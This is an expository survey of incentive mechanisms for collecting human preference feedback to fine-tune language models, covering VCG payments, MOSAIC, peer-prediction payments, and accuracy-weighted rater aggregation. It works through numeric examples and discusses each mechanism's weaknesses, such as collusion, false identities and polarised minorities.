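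*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) asks each rater to divide 100% among the candidate answers according to how much they like each one, instead of comparing them in pairs. In the paper's example, one rater gives the first of two answers 60%, and everyone else gives it 20%. The developer takes the lowest share that anyone gives to each answer and rescales the results to add up to 100%. With honest reports, the first answer gets 33%. If the lone rater claims 87% for it, the first answer gets 60%, the share that rater wanted, however many others disagree.

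Park and colleagues assume that raters want the combined result to be as close as possible to their own opinion. Each rater pays the amount by which including their opinion increases the others' total distance from the result. The developer has to choose the result that minimises the total distance from all the raters' opinions. For one common measure, the KL divergence from each opinion to the result, this is the average of the opinions.

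Suppose two raters honestly give the first answer 60% and 20%, so the average is 40%. The first rater's distance from the result is 0.081 and the charge is 0.092, for a total of 0.173. By claiming 100%, this rater could move the average to 60% and reduce the distance to zero, but the charge would rise to 0.335.

This proof depends heavily on what raters want. A rater who slightly prefers the first answer may want the system to give it every time, not 60% of the time, and the charge would then not align that rater's interests with everyone else's. The payments are also calculated separately for each question, so a rater who is the only one to label a question is charged nothing, even though the label may affect how the trained model responds to other prompts.

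### When the developer can't find the best model

VCG guarantees honesty only if the developer finds the outcome with the highest total value. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, point out that finding this outcome is infeasible for language models and that the guarantee can fail when the solution is only approximate. The payments proposed by Sun and colleagues have the same problem unless the developer is choosing from a small fixed set of models, because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reliably find the optimum.

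Soumalias and colleagues avoid the problem by not training a model. In their mechanism, MOSAIC, advertisers compete to influence a chatbot's reply. The chatbot writes several candidate replies, each advertiser scores them, and the mechanism draws one at random, with odds that favour high total scores and replies the original chatbot would be likely to give. These odds are exactly optimal for the given candidates, even if much better replies exist outside that set. On those candidates, MOSAIC's payments are the same as affine maximiser payments, so scoring honestly is each advertiser's best strategy for any number of candidates.

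Suppose two candidates are equally likely without an advertiser's participation. The advertiser values the one that mentions its brand at 1 and the other at 0. With the penalty strength set to 1, its participation raises the probability of the mention to 73%. It pays 0.11 and keeps 0.62, compared with 0.50 if it had stayed out. However, an advertiser that dislikes some of the candidates can end up with less than zero.

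The researchers ran MOSAIC 1,250 times on Llama-2-7b-chat, using 50 questions and two invented advertisers. With 20 candidate answers, MOSAIC came close to the quality they estimated for the optimal model, using about five times the computation of an ordinary answer. This worked only when the chatbot had descriptions of the advertisers while writing the candidates. The proof treats the candidates as given, so it doesn't cover an advertiser that slants its description to change what the chatbot writes. Soumalias and colleagues say the descriptions should be easy to verify.

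Companies can have software score every reply, but a human rater can't score them all, so MOSAIC would need a separately fitted reward model to score the replies for each person. Fitting that model would reintroduce the errors in estimating preferences from comparisons.

### Extra training runs

The payment formula compares the final model with a model trained without each group, so n groups require n extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The first selects each comparison model from the versions saved during the main run. This needs no extra training, but a group's report affects which versions exist, so honest reporting is no longer guaranteed to be its best strategy. They argue that this effect is too complex for a group to exploit in practice.

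The other shortcut trains each comparison model without the group in question but stops training early. The group still can't affect the comparison model, so the guarantee holds. But if the unfinished model serves the other groups worse than the final model does, the payment becomes negative and the developer owes the group money.

In its most extreme form, the second shortcut needs no extra training, because the developer uses the initial model as the comparison. In the example with outputs A and B, the developer would then pay 0.092 to group 1 for an honest report and nothing for the lie. The difference between the two payments is the same as before, so honesty is still best. The developer saves computation but has to pay subsidies, which could be large with thousands of raters.

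### Money, wages and minority opinions

Because all these schemes measure value in money, the developer must set a price for one unit of value, even when the reward models are scaled. In the table, doubling the claimed size raises the first group's value by 2.49 and its payment by 4.75. If a unit of value were worth twice the set price to this group, perhaps because it has a larger budget, the lie would be profitable. Richer groups could therefore buy more influence.

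Hired raters expect to be paid, not charged. Park and colleagues suggest that companies could adjust each rater's pay or that a government agency could tax raters. A developer could also subtract the charge from a fixed wage, which would leave the incentives unchanged because the wage doesn't depend on the report. But a contractor who doesn't care how the system behaves would do best to report no preference and avoid the charge. If the job is to apply the developer's guidelines, the charge would penalise the contractor for doing that job. VCG payments suit participants who care how the system behaves, such as the departments and hospitals that Sun and colleagues have in mind.

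People with unusual opinions also pay more, even when they are honest. Suppose that under the averaging rule of Park and colleagues, one rater gives an answer 60% and nine give it 20%. The lone rater pays 0.041, about 85 times as much as each of the others. This follows from charging raters for their effect on everyone else, but it could drive away the raters whose views are hardest for the developer to find. Returning the money is difficult because a refund that depends on a rater's own report would change their incentives.

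The payments also require each participant to have one settled valuation. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that AI agents lack one because their preferences depend on the prompt, and it proves that for any payment scheme, some assignment of prompts makes honest reporting a losing strategy. This matters if AI models supply the comparisons, but if a person or company fixes the prompt in advance, the developer can charge them as the participant instead. The difficulty isn't unique to AI agents, since people's preferences also change with wording and context.

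### Collusion and false identities

VCG guarantees honesty only for participants who act alone. Suppose two raters each value G at 0.1 and a third values F at 1. With honest reports, F wins. If one of the first two claims to value G at 2, G wins, but that rater pays 0.9. If both claim 2, G wins and would still win if one of them were absent, so neither pays anything.

Each conspirator has to trust the other, because if one reports honestly, the other owes the 0.9. But someone with two accounts can submit both false reports and get the outcome they want for free. Scaling each person's values doesn't prevent this when groups report their own sizes. A developer who uses VCG payments therefore has to verify identities and group sizes, which is easier with a few hospitals than with a chatbot's anonymous users.

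### Objectives that don't add up

The payment works because the objective is a sum, which lets the developer separate one group's value from the rest. Sun and colleagues note that this fails for MaxMin-RLHF and for Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities together. For such objectives, they cite Jean-Charles Rochet's general condition for whether any payment could make honest reporting the best strategy, but they say it is difficult to check.

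The earlier MaxMin-RLHF example fails this condition. The method chooses F if the first rater reports 1/2 for F and 3/4 for G, but G if they report 0.2 for F and 0.3 for G. To stop someone with the first set of values from giving the second report, the charge for the second report must be at least 0.25 higher than the charge for the first. But to stop someone with the second set of values from giving the first report, the difference can be at most 0.1, so no payment satisfies both.

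The two sets of values differ only in scale, so rescaling each rater's values to make the highest equal 1 would remove this conflict. It would also remove the information MaxMin-RLHF needs to identify and protect whoever is worst off.

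## Rewarding agreement with other raters or accuracy

Most hired raters care mainly about their pay, so a developer may want to make that pay depend on honesty instead of charging raters for influence. The developer can't check a stated preference against a right answer, but can compare it with other people's answers. In peer prediction, the developer pays raters based on how their reports relate to one another. For questions that events later settle, such as whether a road was congested, the developer can instead give more weight to raters who turned out to be right.

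### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest scheme pays two raters whenever they give the same answer about the same pair. Suppose three outputs have Bradley–Terry scores of 1, 0 and −1, and no rater knows in advance which output has which score. Two truthful raters agree about 67% of the time. If both always pick the output on the left, they agree every time without reading the outputs. A developer can prevent this by shuffling the sides separately for each rater, but the raters could then both pick the longer output.

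Paying raters for agreement also encourages those who act alone to over-report the majority answer, as Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*. Suppose raters judge 10% of requests harmful, and when one rater judges a request harmful, a colleague agrees only 40% of the time. A rater who thinks a request is harmful is then more likely to match the colleague by calling it harmless.

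Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed a subtler payment, which Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett analyse in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016). The developer turns each report into a forecast of a colleague's report and scores the forecast. In the example, "harmful" becomes a 40% forecast that the colleague will also say "harmful", and "harmless" becomes a 7% forecast. The developer uses a proper scoring rule, which gives raters the highest expected score when the forecast matches their real belief. Honesty is therefore the best reply to honest colleagues. But if everyone always says "harmless", the forecasts are almost perfect. Under one common rule with a maximum score of 1, each rater earns 0.99, compared with an average of 0.84 for honesty. Kong and colleagues show that when there are two possible answers, a developer can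 generally adjust the payment so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium, but the developer must know the 10% and the 40% in advance.

### A bonus for one match and a penalty for another

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, propose a payment for pairwise comparisons that doesn't require this knowledge. It uses three outputs, a, b and c. One rater compares a with b, another compares c with b, and another compares c with a. Write x, y and z for their answers, each equal to 1 if the rater picks the output named first in that pair and −1 otherwise. The rater who compared a with b receives

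x × y − x × z

This is a bonus for matching the answer about c and b, minus a penalty for matching the answer about c and a. For a rater who picks a, the payment is

- 2 if the other two answers put a above c and c above b
- −2 if they put b above c and c above a
- 0 if c wins both of its comparisons or loses both.

The payment is −2 exactly when the three answers form a cycle. If everyone always picks the output named first, the bonus and the penalty cancel, so nobody earns anything.

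The payment works because if a is better than b, any other output should find b easier to beat than a. Under the Bradley–Terry model, let q(i, j) = 2σ(s(i) − s(j)) − 1, the chance that i beats j minus the chance that j beats i. When all three raters are truthful, the expected payment is the average of

q(a, b) × [q(c, b) − q(c, a)]

over the possible scores. If a has a higher score than b, the first factor is positive. The bracket is positive too, because σ is an increasing function and c's score exceeds b's by more than it exceeds a's. If b has the higher score, both factors are negative. The product is positive either way, and flipping the report reverses its sign. Truth is therefore the best reply to truth, provided that the rater had no reason to favour any of the outputs before looking at them.

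If a, b and c are randomly assigned the scores 1, 0 and −1, q is 0.46 for a gap of 1 and 0.76 for a gap of 2. The product q(a, b) × q(c, b) is 0.35 when b has the highest or lowest score and −0.21 when b is in the middle, so it averages 0.163. The product q(a, b) × q(c, a) averages −0.163. The expected payment for reporting truthfully is the difference between these averages, 0.327.

| Report, when the other two raters are truthful | Chance of 2 | Chance of 0 | Chance of −2 | Average |
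|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 29% | 58% | 13% | 0.33 |
| Random | 21% | 58% | 21% | 0.00 |
| Flipped | 13% | 58% | 29% | −0.33 |

The gap between the first two rows also gives raters a reason to read the outputs. If the developer multiplies every payment by s, reading is worthwhile for a rater who would accept less than 0.33s for the effort.

The proof uses only one property of the Bradley–Terry model, called strong stochastic transitivity. If a beats b more than half the time and b beats c more than half the time, this property requires a to beat c more often than a beats b and more often than b beats c. It isn't enough for a to beat c more than half the time. If the best output beats the middle one 90% of the time and the middle one beats the worst 90% of the time, but the best beats the worst only 60% of the time, a truthful rater loses 0.21 on average. Something like this could happen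 if people find similar outputs, such as two drafts of one poem, much easier to compare than different ones.

The developer needs at least three outputs per prompt and answers about all three pairs. Chen and colleagues show how to extend any list of pairs to meet this requirement, with at most six times as many comparisons. They also prove that their payment is essentially unique. If another payment makes truthful answers best whenever the bonus answer is more likely than the penalty answer to match the rater's own, it differs from theirs only in scale and in amounts that the rater's answer can't affect.

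"Truthful" has a narrower meaning here than in the earlier definition of an honest Bradley–Terry rater. In the model, the rater gets one noisy impression of which output is better and knows nothing else about the outputs. A rater who knew all three scores would earn 0.51 on average by always picking the better output, but only 0.33 by choosing at random with the Bradley–Terry probabilities. The payment therefore discourages well-informed raters from reversing a preference but encourages them to exaggerate it. If they all exaggerate, the fitted score gaps will be too large.

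### Tests with rankings and with people

Chen and colleagues tested the payment on an existing dataset in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi. To limit violations of their assumptions, they focused on a narrow group of 249 women aged 30 to 49 who had mostly grown up in the Kanto region or Shizuoka and had spent more than five minutes on the ranking. For each woman, they repeatedly drew three kinds of sushi and two other people at random, read the three comparisons off the rankings, and averaged 100 payments.

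With the real rankings, 76% of the women had a positive average payment, and the mean was 0.137. When the researchers replaced everyone's comparisons with random ones, about half had a positive average. Luck accounts for part of the 24% of women without a positive average under the real rankings, because an average of 100 payments of −2, 0 or 2 has a standard error of about 0.13. Among all 5,000 people in the dataset, the mean was 0.138 and 78.5% had a positive average, so selecting only these women made little difference.

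The payment worked even though only 69% of the sushi triples in the selected group satisfied strong stochastic transitivity. But honest answers earned less than half as much as in the example with scores of 1, 0 and −1. The test also used rankings that people had given for other reasons, so it measures what honest answers would have earned, not whether the payment would make people more honest.

Kong and colleagues describe an experiment by Gao and colleagues on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants were truthful more often when they received a flat fee than when they received peer-prediction payments. The task took almost no effort, and the researchers told participants the payoffs but not that honesty was an equilibrium. A developer could explain that, but the result still suggests that a payment can make people look for ways to exploit it when they would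 otherwise just have answered.

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* cites research in which a substantial number of workers on the same site falsely claimed the demographic traits, experience or devices that better-paid tasks required. They lied about their identity and background, not about which output they preferred, but developers often hire raters from the same group of people.

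### Shared tricks, minority tastes and outside motives

If every rater flips every answer, each earns as much as if everyone were truthful, because reversing all three answers leaves the payment unchanged. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no mechanism can avoid this without extra knowledge about how answers are distributed. In practice, a few questions with obvious answers would expose raters who all flip. Raters also have no financial reason to start flipping, since anyone who flips alone loses money.

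A shortcut shared by all raters is more worrying. Chen and colleagues prove that honest reporting earns at least as much as any other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy. However, they define a strategy as a rule that turns a rater's impression into a report, so their proof doesn't cover rules based on other visible features. Suppose every rater picks the longer output. The payment is 2 when c's length falls between those of the other two outputs and 0 otherwise. If every ordering of the three lengths is equally likely, the average payment is 0.67, twice what honest reporting earns in the example. No rater could gain by being the only one to return to honest answers. The raters wouldn't need to talk to each other to adopt this rule, because length is an obvious cue and measuring it takes less effort than reading.

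The payment also assumes that the chance of each answer doesn't depend on who gives it. Chen and colleagues warn that polarised groups break this assumption, such as people who buy new phones early for their features and people who wait for a cheap, stable model. Suppose 30% of raters have exactly the opposite scores from the other 70%. With scores of 1, 0 and −1, a truthful member of the minority loses 0.13 on average and could gain 0.13 by flipping their answers. Once the whole minority flips, everyone earns 0.33 and the developer's data contain no sign that the minority exists.

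Finally, Chen and colleagues assume that raters care only about pay. If the developer scales the payment by s, flipping one answer changes a rater's expected pay from 0.327s to −0.327s, a loss of about 0.65s. The rater will stay truthful only if they expect to gain less than this from the false label's effect on the system. If a rater values this effect at 10 cents, s has to exceed 15 cents, and single payments then range from about −31 to 31 cents. For a company that expects to gain $1,000 from a false label, s would have to exceed $1,500. With data like the sushi rankings, where a rater expects to earn 0.137s for a truthful answer, flipping it loses only 0.27s, so s would have to be larger still.

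Negative payments are awkward for hired workers, but the developer can add a fixed amount without changing the incentives. Chen and colleagues suggest adding 1 to each payment, but the lowest payment would still be −1. Adding 2 makes the possible payments 0, 2 and 4. In the example, a truthful rater would then average 2.33 and a careless one 2.00, so most of the budget would go to pay that doesn't depend on honesty.

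### Cutoffs, lotteries and rankings

A rater may care about something other than average pay. A worker may need a certain score to receive a bonus or keep the job, and a student grading classmates may care only about the letter grade that the score produces. Honesty can be the wrong choice for such people even when it is best on average.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with the peer truth serum, which pays more for matching another rater on a rare answer. In the earlier example, a match on "harmful" pays 10 and a match on "harmless" pays 1.11. An honest rater averages 1.33 per request, while a rater who always says "harmful" averages 1.00. But the honest rater gets the 10 on only 4% of requests, compared with 10% for the rater who always says "harmful", so someone who needs a 10 does better by lying.

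The stronger standard they propose is stochastic dominance, which requires honesty to give at least as high a chance as any lie of reaching each possible score. Anyone who prefers higher scores will then want to be honest. A single bonus-penalty payment meets this standard. In the table above, honesty gives a 29% chance of earning 2 and an 87% chance of earning at least 0, compared with 13% and 71% for a flipped report. Zhang and colleagues show that the property can fail when a mechanism adds up several payments that reuse the same answers.

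One fix is to convert the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. On a scale from −2 to 2, for example, an average score of 1 gives a 75% chance. People who prefer winning to losing then want the highest average score. But the lottery adds luck, so the pay reflects the quality of the work less closely. Running a separate lottery for each batch of questions reduces the luck but doesn't remove it.

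Their other proposal, enforced agreement, applies to questions with two answers. The mechanism sets in advance how often each answer may count. If the limit is 50 out of 100 and a rater picks the left output 70 times, the mechanism changes 20 of those answers, chosen at random, before counting matches. Always picking left then earns no more than guessing. The guarantee holds only if a rater who gives an answer is more likely than other raters to have a colleague who gives the same one. In simulations with two answers, enforced agreement usually tracked effort more closely than the other methods that met the stronger standard.

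*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026) achieves stochastic dominance without lotteries by asking for rankings. A rater gains a point for each pair that they and a colleague put in the same order and loses a point for each pair they put in opposite orders, summed over all colleagues. The rankings A, B, C and B, A, C agree on two pairs and disagree on one, which gives 1 point. If three outputs have scores of 1, 0 and −1 and raters rank them with Bradley–Terry noise, a truthful ranking earns an average of about 1 point per colleague, on a scale from −3 to 3.

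The guarantee holds even if raters know much more than they report, such as how much better one output seemed than another, and even if some raters are more accurate than others. The main condition is that for any two items, a rater is more likely to perceive them in their true order than to have the same impressions with the two items swapped. Several standard ranking models satisfy it, including one whose pairwise choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. But there must be a single true order for everyone, so the method doesn't help with polarised groups.

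Everyone could still submit the same fixed ranking and earn the maximum. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* recommends shuffling and rephrasing the outputs separately for each rater, so that raters have no common labels to coordinate on. The paper proves that, without common labels, raters earn the highest average reward only if they all report honestly or all reverse their rankings. However, shuffling won't hide a large difference in length between outputs, and rephrasing may change the qualities that the developer wants raters to judge.

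Asking for rankings also takes more work from each rater, and at least two raters must judge every pair. If raters see different subsets of the items, the mechanism has to score each rater against one randomly chosen colleague, because summing scores from several colleagues can break stochastic dominance. In tests on simulated data and the sushi rankings, the payment responded more strongly to the quality of a report, relative to the payment's random variation, than the alternatives did.

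### Weights that raters earn through accuracy

When events later reveal the right answer, a developer doesn't need to rely on other raters' opinions. Hao and Duan proposed in 2024 that the system adjust each rater's weight according to their past accuracy. Raters report a probability, r, that the first of two answers is the correct one. The system combines these probabilities in a weighted average and trains on the result. After learning the outcome, which is 1 if the first answer was correct and 0 otherwise, it updates each rater's weight:

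new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average of (r − outcome)²)

Everyone starts with a weight of 1, and α controls how fast errors reduce it.

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so it makes honest probabilities the best report. A rater whose belief is 0.7 expects a squared error of

0.7 × (1 − r)² + 0.3 × r² = (r − 0.7)² + 0.21

Suppose a rater believes the outcome will be 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. If the system penalizes the squared distance between the report r and the outcome, the expected penalty is 0.21 for an honest report and 0.30 for a report of 1. If it used the plain distance instead, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for an honest report and 0.30 for a report of 1, so raters would exaggerate.

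The update rule matters as well as the error measure. A standard alternative called Hedge multiplies the weight by exp(−η × squared error). With η = 1, the rater with a belief of 0.7 maximises their expected weight by reporting 0.81. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) extends the method and also examines a common statistical technique that estimates raters' reliability from how well their reports fit together. A rater can gain under this technique by always siding with the majority, the same problem that arises when raters are paid for agreement.

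Both papers measure performance by regret, the system's total squared error minus that of the single best rater, whom the system could identify only in hindsight. With N raters and T rounds, a suitable choice of α keeps regret below

3 × √(T × ln N / 2)

For five raters and 500 rounds, the bound is 60, or 0.12 per round. The total grows only with the square root of T, so the bound falls to 0.012 per round after 50,000 rounds. The bound is of little use for short runs. For five raters and 20 rounds, it is 0.60 per round, although reporting 0.5 every time would keep the squared error at or below 0.25.

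The 2026 paper also bounds the effect of wrongly recorded outcomes. If the error rate is at most ε, the best false report differs from the rater's belief by at most ε, and average regret rises by at most 2ε. Another version of the method consults only one rater per round, and its regret also grows with the square root of T.

The proof of honesty assumes that a rater wants the highest expected weight. But influence depends on the rater's share of the total weight, which also changes when other raters make mistakes. Suppose two raters have equal weights, α is 0.27, and one of them reports 1. If the other's belief is 0.7, that rater gets the highest expected share by reporting 0.68. The difference is small, but it means the theorem doesn't quite cover raters who want influence.

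Raters who want to change what the system learns are a larger problem. They can report honestly until their reports carry more weight, then lie about something they care about, especially just before they leave.

The starting weight of new accounts also matters. In the example with five raters and 500 rounds, the theorem sets α at about 0.053. A well-calibrated rater with an average squared error of 0.21 would end with a weight of about 0.0035, so a newcomer who started at 1 would have almost 300 times as much influence. The 2026 paper proves that a more accurate newcomer will eventually overtake an established rater, but it assumes that the newcomer starts with the lower weight. A platform would have to enforce this, or unreliable raters could regain influence by registering again.

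### Two accounts of why the median fails

Hao and Duan (2024) argue that using the median gives raters a reason to lie when the system collects feedback repeatedly. In their account, each rater wants their own report to be the median, so all the reports converge on a single number that may be unrelated to what any rater believes.

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* drops that argument. It cites Moulin's result that a median is truthful for people who want the outcome to be close to their own view, and proves only that using the median fails to identify which raters are accurate. Its conclusion still lists the median among the methods that are "not truthful", though none of its proofs show this.

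The two accounts differ because they assume that raters want different things. Suppose the system takes the median of three raters' reports, and their beliefs are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. If the third rater wants the result to be as close to 0.9 as possible, honesty is best, as Moulin proved. If they want the system to pick the number they report, they should report 0.6. The 2024 paper says that raters want to pull the result towards their own preference, so Moulin's argument applies to them. Repetition doesn't change this, because a median gives no rater more weight for past reports.

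The objection about learning is stronger. Suppose one of three raters always reports the outcome correctly, while the other two report 0.2 when the outcome is 1 and 0.8 when it is 0. The median then has a squared error of 0.64 in every round, whereas accuracy-based weights would gradually shift influence to the accurate rater. But if most raters are accurate, the median is accurate from the first round and accuracy-based weights help less.

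### Experiments with accuracy-based weights

The 2026 paper first simulated five raters with different levels of accuracy. After 500 rounds, the most accurate rater had over 90% of the total weight. When the system consulted only one rater per round, the most accurate rater's share reached nearly 80% after 2,500 rounds.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to predict whether radio channels were busy. The data came from about 500,000 real transmissions. Separate estimates from sensors of varying quality stood in for the raters. Each of 20 rounds used 20,000 examples for training and 5,000 for testing. Accuracy-based weights gave the highest win rate of the methods tested, for four sizes of GPT-2 and for 5, 15 and 25 simulated raters, and the median came next.

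The win rate counts the test questions that the fine-tuned model gets right and the original model gets wrong. It doesn't count the reverse, so a method could have a high win rate even if the fine-tuned model gets many questions wrong that the original got right.

The paper attributes the poor results of Hedge to untruthful reports. But with five raters and 20 rounds, the theorem's recommended α is about 0.27. If η is the same, a rater with a belief of 0.7 gains most under Hedge by reporting 0.72. A shift that small is unlikely to ruin the training data, so the result probably depends on how the researchers simulated lying. No person decided what to report in these tests or in the tests of payments for influence.

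### Questions that no outcome will settle

All of these results depend on an outcome that someone can check. Road sensors can confirm a traffic jam, and later transmission records can show whether a channel was in use. No comparable record will show which of two answers about abortion was fairer.

The 2024 paper applied the method to summaries of forum posts, with simulated preferences, and assumed that customers' later experience would reveal which summary was better. If 60% of customers prefer the first summary, a rater minimizes their expected error by reporting 0.6, whatever they think of the summaries. The method therefore rewards raters for forecasting customers' opinions. This is useful to a developer who wants raters to report what a community thinks, but it doesn't elicit the raters' own preferences. It may also give one good forecaster over 90% of the weight, which is sensible for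 traffic reports but not for choosing whose values a system should follow.
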